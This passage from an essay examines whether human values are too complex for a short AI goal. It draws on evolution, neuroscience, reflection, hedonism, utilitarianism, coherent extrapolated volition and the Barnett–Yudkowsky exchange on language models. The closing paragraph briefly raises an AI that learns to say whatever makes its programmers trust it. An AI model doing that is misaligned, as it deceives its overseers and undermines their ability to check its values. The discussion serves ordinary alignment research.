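Arbital's article partly concedes this point, accepting that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling what makes something valuable and showing that there is no reason in advance to expect a simple answer. The counting argument is therefore not enough by itself. Defenders of the thesis also need to explain where human values come from and why that process would have made them complicated.

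### Desires left over from evolution

Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, but early animals couldn't plan for that result. Genes spread by producing separate drives in animals that led to reproduction in the conditions of the time, such as a taste for sugar and fat, an interest in sex and an attachment to offspring. People inherited these drives without inheriting a desire to spread their genes. They have sex with contraception and eat sweets that are bad for them because each drive still operates when it doesn't help them reproduce.

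If different human drives arose because they solved different problems, there is no reason to expect people to want one thing for its own sake and everything else only as a means to it. This explanation supports critics of simple goals because it suggests a shared cause for the failure of goals that name one good. Biologists had evidence for it long before anyone proposed a goal for an AI.

The argument is much weaker as evidence about length, because having many drives doesn't imply needing many bits. A hundred drives might take up a few thousand bits if they share most of their machinery, or many millions if they don't. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds no more than about 750 megabytes. That puts an upper limit on how much information about what to want people can inherit. The thesis needs a lower limit, and the history of evolution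 doesn't provide one.

Some drives may also be more accidental than others. Yudkowsky has guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might have something like human boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humor. He thinks pleasure and pain are likely because learning from reward can easily arise through natural selection. Perhaps the values that evolution would produce repeatedly also have the shortest definitions. If they are also the most important values, a compact goal could capture much of what matters and omit mainly the accidental ones. Many people would consider a future without humor a serious loss, but it could still have value.

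Someone could also accept the whole history and conclude that the drives were never the real goal. The comparison with Deep Blue supports this view. Deep Blue's rule for scoring chess positions had 8,000 parts, and the person who made the comparison added that trying to preserve them all while improving the computer would cripple it, because the parts matter only as a way of winning. On this view, human values are also details that we could throw away and rebuild once we knew what they were for.

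Imagining how an engineer would rebuild each system from its goal alone clarifies the reply that people care about the parts themselves. An engineer who knew only that Deep Blue should win could design 8,000 new parts, and nobody who only wanted to win at chess would miss the old ones. If the goal were for humans to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, the engineer would weaken our taste for sugar and give men a passion for donating sperm. A superoptimizer with the same goal might do without people and fill the galaxy with tanks of human DNA. Hardly anyone would accept the redesigned humans or the tanks.

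That rules out reproduction as the goal, but it doesn't rule out every simple aim. A hedonist could say that sugar, sex and children are good for us only because of the pleasure they bring, whatever caused us to want them. The evolutionary argument can't refute this, because it explains why people want many things but doesn't show which of them are worth having.

### How brains assign value

Muehlhauser and Helm look for complexity in the brain, using research available in 2012. Their main evidence is that the brain values things through two interacting processes, a "model-free" one for habits and a "model-based" one for represented goals.

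Two processes don't make a complicated system by themselves, and the rules by which they learn may be short. A common model of habit learning gives each action a value V and changes it after every reward r:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If an action's value starts at 0, each reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the value rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and gradually approaches 10. The rule fits in one line of code, but after a lifetime of experience it could leave a person with different values for thousands of foods, places and activities.

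Much of the complexity in what an adult wants may therefore come from the adult's history. This doesn't give a programmer a compact goal, since the rule can't reproduce the values without the experiences. The programmer would have to include a record of those experiences or let the machine study the adult, which would make the specification indirect. The programmer would also have to say what counts as a reward, which again raises the question of how many inborn drives people have and how long their definitions are.

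Another finding in the same review may seem to favor simplicity. Economists had long said that people behave only "as if" they were maximizing a utility function. Neuroscientists then found neurons in primate brains whose firing rates represent how much the animal expects to value each action it could take. In some situations the animal takes the action with the highest value, and in others it takes the first one to reach a threshold. Firing rates vary randomly, so the same animal may choose differently another time. These findings suggest that the brain can compare very different options, such as eating and resting, on a common scale.

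A common scale in the brain counts against the view that people can't compare different goods at all. Frankena, for example, held that some kinds of satisfaction differ too much to be added up on one scale. He could answer that an animal's ability to choose between two things doesn't show how good either is. But even if the brain's scale measured real value, it wouldn't show that value has a short specification. Everything in a supermarket has a price in dollars, but the price list still has thousands of lines. Muehlhauser and Helm report that the brain may calculate the value of a single object by combining separate values for many of its properties, so the calculation could be long even though it produces one number.

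Some of the apparent complexity may also come from interference between the two processes. Someone who has decided to quit smoking may light a cigarette out of habit, and an observer who saw only this behavior would infer a confused set of preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the model-based process might contain a hidden, more consistent utility function that the person would endorse on reflection, and they hope that researchers could eventually extract it from the brain. That would be progress towards an indirect specification, but the function could be consistent and still take as long to write down as the habits.

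Their evidence about moral judgment is hard to interpret for a related reason. They cite experiments in which people's moral judgments changed when they could smell freshly baked bread or felt clean. A complete model of human moral judgment would have to include these effects, but few people would want a superintelligence to take account of them when deciding how to treat people.

### Motives and endorsed values

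The bread is a simple example of a gap in all the evidence from evolution and neuroscience. That evidence concerns the motives people have now, and people might not endorse all those motives after long reflection. Dai made this objection in 2011. He accepted that human motivation is complex but thought most of it could turn out to be mere behavior, which people would discard in reflective equilibrium. For instance, some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some people easily become addicted to gambling. A full description of their brains would have to include these facts, but a description of their values might not.

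Dai thought the same might be true of boredom, one of Yudkowsky's main examples of a value we can't do without. He asked himself why he disliked the idea of a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing forever, and found an aversion to things that look too easy. The only source he could think of for that aversion was a wish to appear to be someone who likes a challenge, and he didn't want to base his real preferences on that.

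He also thought it was misleading to ask which values people would discard. In his view, people begin with intuitions and have to create preferences from them, so they need a reason to include boredom, not a reason to leave it out. The list is then short by default unless somebody argues for more items. Someone who starts with all their present desires, and removes one only when they find a reason to, will probably end up with a longer list. Neither starting point is obviously right.

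A participant posting as cousin_it doubted that reflection would remove as much as Dai suggested. He expected that most people who say they want simple values wouldn't agree to lose boredom, sympathy, or the desire not to have an outside agent control their lives too closely. He also noted that the result could depend heavily on the first step. If people could modify their own minds, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simpler values, while Dai would begin by weakening his own. They could then end up with very different values even if both reflected carefully.

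Another participant argued that many values give the people who hold them reasons to keep them. A father who wonders whether to stop caring about his son will consider what would happen to the son, and that gives him a reason to refuse. Someone who likes variety would find the prospect of losing that taste dull. The complexity of human desires might therefore survive reflection, because people use those same desires to decide which ones to keep.

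One reply was that many false beliefs also lead people to reject the evidence against them. A conspiracy theorist may dismiss all contrary evidence as part of the conspiracy, but that is no reason to keep the theory. The comparison works if there are moral facts that a person's values could fail to match, as there are facts about the conspiracy. If there aren't, it is hard to say what mistake the father makes in judging the change as someone who loves his son. So the strength of this defense depends on whether moral realism is true, as does, in part, the strength of the counting argument.

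The participant who described values as self-defending was more confident of another claim, that even the simplest moral theories leave many independent choices open. A utilitarian has to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether storing a larger number in a machine's memory makes its pleasure more valuable, and whether to maximize total or average happiness. Dai replied that these choices may show that programmers are unlikely to get the values right by hand, but not that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximizer's.

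A goal can be short and still hard to find. Suppose a theory leaves ten questions open, each with two possible answers. The theory then has 1,024 versions, and a programmer who guessed would almost certainly pick the wrong one. But recording the right answers takes only ten bits, plus whatever the definitions need. So the thesis could still be true even if people would endorse a short theory after reflection.

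Muehlhauser and Helm think reflection might simplify values, because people would resolve contradictions among their preferences and reject some that are accidents of culture and evolution. In one of their examples, Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. If she could choose her desires, she would drop that one. But reflection can also make values more complicated. Someone who starts with the rule that lying is always wrong may add several exceptions after thinking about surprise parties and about lying to a murderer to protect a friend.

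A later commenter on Dai's post argues that reflection ranks desires more than it removes them. The commenter approves of working on a novel more than of reading funny websites, but sees nothing wrong with the websites after a good day's writing. Removing the weaker desire would only take away a pleasure that didn't interfere with anything important. The commenter suggests that reflection might simplify what people approve of but could never simplify what they like, and that a future with only the approved activities would be dull and puritanical. If that is right, a good specification has to include many things that nobody would put in a moral theory.

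People may also reach different conclusions. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place are still close together after ten meters, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction can put them far apart. Today a hedonist and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences both favor better health, because it serves both aims. With advanced technology, the hedonist might favor a life of undifferentiated bliss with almost no preferences left in it, and the two would no longer agree. Forethought thinks this could happen even if neither makes a factual or logical mistake.

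In that case, some people might end up with simple values and others with complex ones, so there would be no single answer to how long a specification of human value must be. Dai drew a similar conclusion. If the evolutionary argument were sound for endorsed values, it would show that anyone who thinks their own values are simple is mistaken. Without it, defenders of the thesis may be able to say only that such a person's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values. This weaker claim may still be enough for choosing the goal of a powerful AI. A future that nearly everyone can accept must be acceptable to people whose values stay complex, and pursuing a hedonist's short goal probably wouldn't lead to such a future.

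The participant who defended the antiprediction thought it hardly mattered whether values are simple. If nobody knows the simple answer, people remain uncertain about many possibilities, and an AI would have to represent that complicated uncertainty. Dai disagreed, because someone who thinks the answer could be simple has a reason to spend the next few decades looking for it. If they found it, they could program it into an AI directly, and an indirect method such as coherent extrapolated volition would no longer be the obvious choice.

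Even proof that people's endorsed values are complex would not be enough to establish the thesis, because a goal might leave out most of those values and still lead to a good future. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", which it values far above everything else. The alien's values are at least as complex as ours, but an AI that inherited all of them would create a very simple universe.

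Dai suspected that humans might be a little like this alien. Someone with the resources of a galaxy could easily satisfy most of our desires, and further resources might help satisfy only a few. Suppose a person values eighteen goods. Seventeen can contribute at most one unit of value each, and the other can contribute up to 10,000. An AI that pursued only the last good could produce 10,000 of the possible 10,017 units, or about 99.8%. Dai noted that this result holds only if the values of different goods add instead of multiplying. He didn't know whether human values have this structure, or what the future would look like if they do.

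## What would count as a counterexample

If human values resemble those of Dai's alien, a short goal could refute the complexity-of-value thesis, but someone would have to produce it. Whether it refuted the thesis would depend on exactly what the thesis rules out.

### The truth condition

According to Arbital, the thesis is true if there is no reliably knowable way to give an AI object-level preferences of low complexity that would lead it to achieve enough of the possible value. This covers only methods of AI development that are viable and acceptable in the real world. Each qualification excludes something that might otherwise count as a counterexample.

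"Reliably knowable" excludes a formula that works but that nobody could recognize. The most direct way to recognize a good goal would be to give it to a powerful AI and watch what happened, but that would risk everyone's future, and the condition allows only acceptable methods.

One reader of the article thought people were obviously not ready to commit irrevocably to a concrete statement of what they want, even if every human were certain of wanting nothing but as much diamond as possible. Such people would have good reasons to hesitate, because they would have to decide whether an impure crystal counts and make sure that their definition still picked out diamond if their theory of atoms turned out to be wrong. If even they couldn't reliably know that their specification was right, the thesis would be true of a species with about the simplest values imaginable, and its truth would be little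 evidence of how complex human values are.

A reply to this comment points out that the difficulty makes even small tasks dangerous. If there were simple and robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, people could order an AI to paint all the cars pink without worrying that it would fill galaxies with pink cars, and they could decide humanity's long-term future later.

"Low complexity" has no numerical threshold. Arbital says that Frankena's list won't fit on one page of Python code, and a page of fifty lines with eighty characters each holds at most 32,000 bits. Its example of a simple program is a computer with a hundred internal states that reruns the history of evolution. If that computer uses two symbols, it has 200 rules. Each rule chooses one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of 101 next states (counting "stop"). The whole table therefore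 takes 200 × log₂(404), or about 1,730 bits. A goal of 10,000 bits would be compact by the one-page standard but not by the hundred-state standard.

The condition excludes the evolution program because running it would be neither viable nor acceptable. So a short description of value could exist, and people could even know about it, without refuting the thesis.

"Enough of the possible value" is just as flexible. Arbital mentions 90% and "even 20%" as adequate amounts, and the choice between them can decide the question. If the square-root rule applies to Frankena's eighteen goods, a goal has to include fifteen of them to reach 90% of the best total, but only one to reach 20%. The goal of maximizing pleasure would then meet the lower standard, and a short definition of pleasure would refute the thesis.

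### Whether anything could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who doubt the dangers of AI, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics offer no standard argument or single text to respond to. The complexity-of-value thesis is definite enough to refute. Under its truth condition, it would be false if someone published a short, fully defined goal and gave everyone good reason to trust a powerful AI with it.

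A defender could escape most challenges by changing the standards afterwards. If a proposed goal took 10,000 bits, the defender could say that compact meant 2,000 at most, and if it led to a future worth 40% of the best, the defender could ask for 90%. Fixing both numbers before looking at any candidate would prevent this. But no number can settle what counts as "reliably knowable", because people can disagree about how much evidence is enough when nobody may run the decisive test.

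A convincing counterexample would have to meet four requirements:

1. Its author has defined every term, down to operations that a computer can carry out.
2. The whole definition is short, by a limit in bits that people agreed on beforehand.
3. It agrees with people's considered judgments about cases that its author didn't use to build it.
4. People would accept the outcome that scores highest on it.

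Nobody may test a proposed specification of human value by pursuing it in the real world, so the substitute is to check whether it agrees with people's judgments about new cases. The most useful cases would compare whole futures rather than pose puzzles about white lies, because a goal can be wrong about small matters and still lead to a good future.

A short rule that fits many judgments is evidence of a pattern in them, even before anyone tests it on new ones. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ rules of at most 200 bits. If 1,000 yes-or-no judgments were as random as coin tosses, the chance that any of those rules fitted them all would be less than 2²⁰¹/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 2⁷⁹⁹. A 200-bit rule that fitted 1,000 real judgments would therefore almost certainly reflect a pattern in them. With only 150 judgments, there are more rules than possible sets of answers, so a perfect fit might be a coincidence.

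The pattern might still fail where it matters most. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 new cases drawn at random, we can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of cases like them. But if it badly overrates one future in a million, the 300 cases would almost certainly include none of those futures, while a machine choosing among a trillion futures would have about a million of them available. It would pick one if any scored higher than the best of the others. The last requirement is therefore separate, and it is the hardest to check. A proof about the highest-scoring outcome would be ideal. Without one, people could have some confidence in a goal that many able critics had tried for years to break without success, provided the critics had to show that their bad outcomes really scored higher.

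### Hedonism

The oldest candidate is hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us from the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has negative value. Jeremy Bentham asserted both. A programmer specifying human value needs only the claim about value, which could be true even if many different things motivate people.

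Unlike most proposed specifications of human value, hedonism has defenders who can accept the outcome its critics find most repellent. An AI told to maximize happiness might fill the universe with hedonium, which LessWrong describes as a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. Some people who expect this result think it would be good.

But nobody can yet tell a machine how to make hedonium, and jacktlab writes in *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* that nobody has even laid out a blueprint for trying. The essay proposes starting from illusionism, the view that experiences are real but lack the private, indescribable qualities that many philosophers attribute to them. If illusionism is right, pleasure is a physical process, and researchers could work out what it consists of. jacktlab sees no reason to assume that basic value requires complexity,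 and so thinks that some forms of hedonium could be very simple.

Even then, someone would have to decide which parts of the process matter. People in pain are inclined to curse, for example, and most animals can't. Few of us would conclude that an animal's pain doesn't count, so the inclination to curse is presumably not what makes pain bad. Whoever writes the definition has to make the same decision about every other feature of pain and pleasure. jacktlab gives illusionism only about a 60% chance of being true. If it is false, and pleasure is something beyond the physical process, the programmer may also need a law specifying which processes produce it.

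Hedonism therefore doesn't fully define value, and we can't say whether a full definition would fit within the length limit. Suppose neuroscientists solve both problems with a definition of 2,000 bits, and a hedonist approves of the resulting universe. Whether this refutes the thesis depends on what "value" means, and Arbital's only restriction is to "reasonable definitions of value".

If some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, the hedonist may be right and everyone else mistaken. The thesis would then be false, provided people could reliably know hedonism was true. The hedonist's approval of a hedonistic future wouldn't be enough evidence, because other people approve of different futures just as sincerely.

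If value depends on what people would endorse after long reflection, the hedonist's approval shows only that one person has simple values. Hedonism would be a counterexample only if nearly everyone came to accept it. The experience-machine studies give little reason to expect that, though they record quick reactions rather than reflection.

### Utilitarianism's open questions

Some utilitarians hope that a precise version of their theory could be written directly into an AI. The list of open choices from the 2011 LessWrong discussion shows how much they would have to specify. One choice is whether to maximize total or average happiness. A machine that maximized the total would choose a million people with a happiness of 2, for a total of 2,000,000, over a thousand people with a happiness of 9, for a total of 9,000. A machine that maximized the average would choose the thousand.

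Another question on the list is what happens to the moral value of a complex AI if someone gradually strips out its intelligence, memory and other capacities. A person who never meets such an AI can leave the question open, but a machine that maximizes total pleasure needs an answer, because it would save resources by building the simplest minds whose pleasure counts. If the rule sets the cutoff slightly too low, the machine could turn the whole universe into machinery that feels nothing.

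Infinite worlds are harder still. A universe might contain infinitely many people with happiness +1 and infinitely many with −1. If we alternate between them, starting with a happy person, the running total never rises above 1, but if we count two happy people for every unhappy one, the total of the same people grows without limit. A utilitarian adding up happiness in this universe therefore needs a rule about the order of counting, and ordinary moral intuitions don't supply one.

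Dai asked whether people who have no intuition about one of these choices could reasonably treat that as indifference instead of uncertainty, which would shorten the list. Someone who doesn't care whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice could let the programmer use whichever rule is shorter. This might work for some of the choices, but it can't work for the cutoff between minds that feel and machinery that doesn't, because a utilitarian cares about that difference more than anything else.

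A reader of Arbital's article offered a shorter list, "life and liberty", with survival as the first goal and freedom as the second. By freedom, the reader meant only freedom within the boundaries that keep existing structures in place, a qualification that would need a long definition or a good deal of judgment. The ranking is also a problem, because if survival always comes first, a machine would take away any freedom that carried even a tiny risk of death, and people might spend their lives in well-guarded shelters.

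### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's own proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, at first looks like a counterexample, because it describes what the AI should do in a few lines and he hoped it would lead to a good future. He introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. The AI would work out the volitions of all humanity on far harder questions and act where they agree.

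The proposal isn't fully defined. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces a description of what Fred would want. He calls this process a "dynamic", but warns that someone could also apply that label to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves.

Even a finished version of extrapolated volition wouldn't refute the thesis, because the truth condition covers only object-level preferences. This exclusion is reasonable, even though it protects the thesis from its best rival. If humans cared only about diamonds, an AI with the goal of extrapolating their volition would make diamonds, whereas an AI with a fixed definition of happiness would still produce what that definition specifies. The thesis is about how much information a goal must contain, and the extrapolating AI gets the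 information about what to produce from people rather than from its goal.

The line is less clear for some ordinary moral theories. A preference utilitarian thinks it is right to satisfy people's preferences, and could present this as the one true goal, to be written directly into the machine. But this machine too would make diamonds in a world of diamond lovers, so the theory is indirect and the thesis doesn't count against it. A person can therefore believe that all of ethics fits into one short principle and still accept the complexity-of-value thesis, as long as the principle refers to what people want.

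The exclusion doesn't leave out an existing solution either. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, quotes a 2017 Arbital passage. According to the passage, a rule for finding out human values from evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves, but every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

### Short instructions to large models

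A language model seems to offer a different kind of short specification. A programmer can write a line of code that asks the model how good an outcome is, and the answers are often sensible. To see whether this makes human values simple, let V stand for those values and M for the model. K(V) and K(M) are their Kolmogorov complexities. K(V|M) is the length of the shortest program that produces V when it already has M to work with. Then, up to a small term,

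K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M)

If we run the shortest program for M, followed by the shortest program that gets from M to V, we produce V. The shortest program for V therefore can't be longer than those two programs combined, apart from a few bits that mark where one ends and the other begins.

If the model takes a trillion bits and the instruction takes a thousand, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000,000,001,000 bits for specifying human values. A specification that long is hardly compact, but its length isn't evidence that values are complex. The model also contains recipes, football results and Finnish grammar, and the part that concerns value might be tiny. The instruction would be equally short whether K(V) was 1,000 bits or a hundred billion.

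In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky gives the extreme case of a genie who shares all your standards of judgment. He says you would need only the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and would really need no wish at all. The wish is short because everything it leaves out is already inside the genie. A participant in the comments on Barnett's essay made the same point by noting that a few bits are enough to tell a machine to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good. Another participant objected that a model built into the machine would be far more useful than a stranger on the phone, because the machine could consult it on every decision and give it all the context. Those are good reasons to prefer the model, but they don't make it any shorter.

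Once a machine has a detailed model of the world, it takes few bits to point to human values within that model. It takes equally few to point to a wrong goal, such as diamonds or the programmers' approval, so a short pointer doesn't by itself make it likely that training will give the machine the right goal.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) tries to compress human preferences into a few written principles. It starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer people preferred in each pair. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choices, the researchers keep the few that explain them best, and a language model then tries to reconstruct the choices from those principles.

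The compression in such an experiment is again relative to the model. A principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" takes about thirty characters, but the model supplies the meaning of "honest". The saving also depends on how accurate the principles are and how many choices they cover. Without any principles, recording 1,000 evenly balanced choices takes 1,000 bits. If a list of principles predicts 75% of them, recording where it goes wrong takes about 811 bits, so the list saves 189. At 90% accuracy, it saves 531. Five principles of a hundred characters each take up to 4,000 bits, which is more than they save in either case, but with 100,000 choices they would save several times that much.

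Some of the remaining errors may be noise, since people don't always make the same choice twice, and no list of principles could or should predict those inconsistencies. The more serious limit is that people were choosing between ordinary answers to ordinary questions. A list could predict all of their choices and still give the highest score to a dreadful future, because no one was asked about such a future.

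### Barnett's challenge

Barnett thinks language models should have changed minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In 2023 Barnett argued that MIRI had described two separate problems. One was to write down a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The other was to make an AI care about that function. His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instruction to fill a cauldron left out other things he cared about.

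GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people intended and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that an adequate solution to the first of MIRI's problems was near, because programmers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer. He was impressed that anyone could consult the model's judgments, whereas a machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He stressed that he wasn't accusing MIRI of having expected AI to misunderstand people.

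Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find human judgments hard to predict. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and argued that nobody has a dependable way to give an AI a chosen goal as one of its preferences. The complexity of human values, he added, makes this unreliability more dangerous than it would be if the goal were a single bit. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use those bearings if anyone could build it, but smoother bearings don't remove the obstacle to building it.

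Barnett answered that this missed his point, because he had claimed progress on only one of the two problems. He seems right that better prediction can matter if it gives programmers a function they can use, and Yudkowsky seems right that having the function doesn't make a machine pursue it. A year later Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept the conclusion. He wrote that people around 2015 had imagined an AI following a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

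None of this refutes the complexity-of-value thesis, and Barnett doesn't say it does. He disputes how much the thesis matters. He thinks the argument from complexity mainly shows that an AI has to learn human values instead of getting them from hand-written code, which rules out only "extremely naive approaches". If programmers froze a language model and used its ratings as an AI's permanent goal, the goal would be direct and complete, but it would take an enormous number of bits to specify. Defenders of the thesis say that this kind of specification is necessary.

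Whether the model would also be a good goal is a separate question. Barnett asks only that it judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, so a powerful optimizer could still find an outcome that the model rated highly by mistake. A human judge would have the same problem, since people also make mistakes and nobody has ever had to rate every outcome such an optimizer could construct. Arbital adds that programmers should be suspicious of an AI that keeps giving correct moral answers without an obvious source for them, because it may have learned to say whatever makes them trust it.
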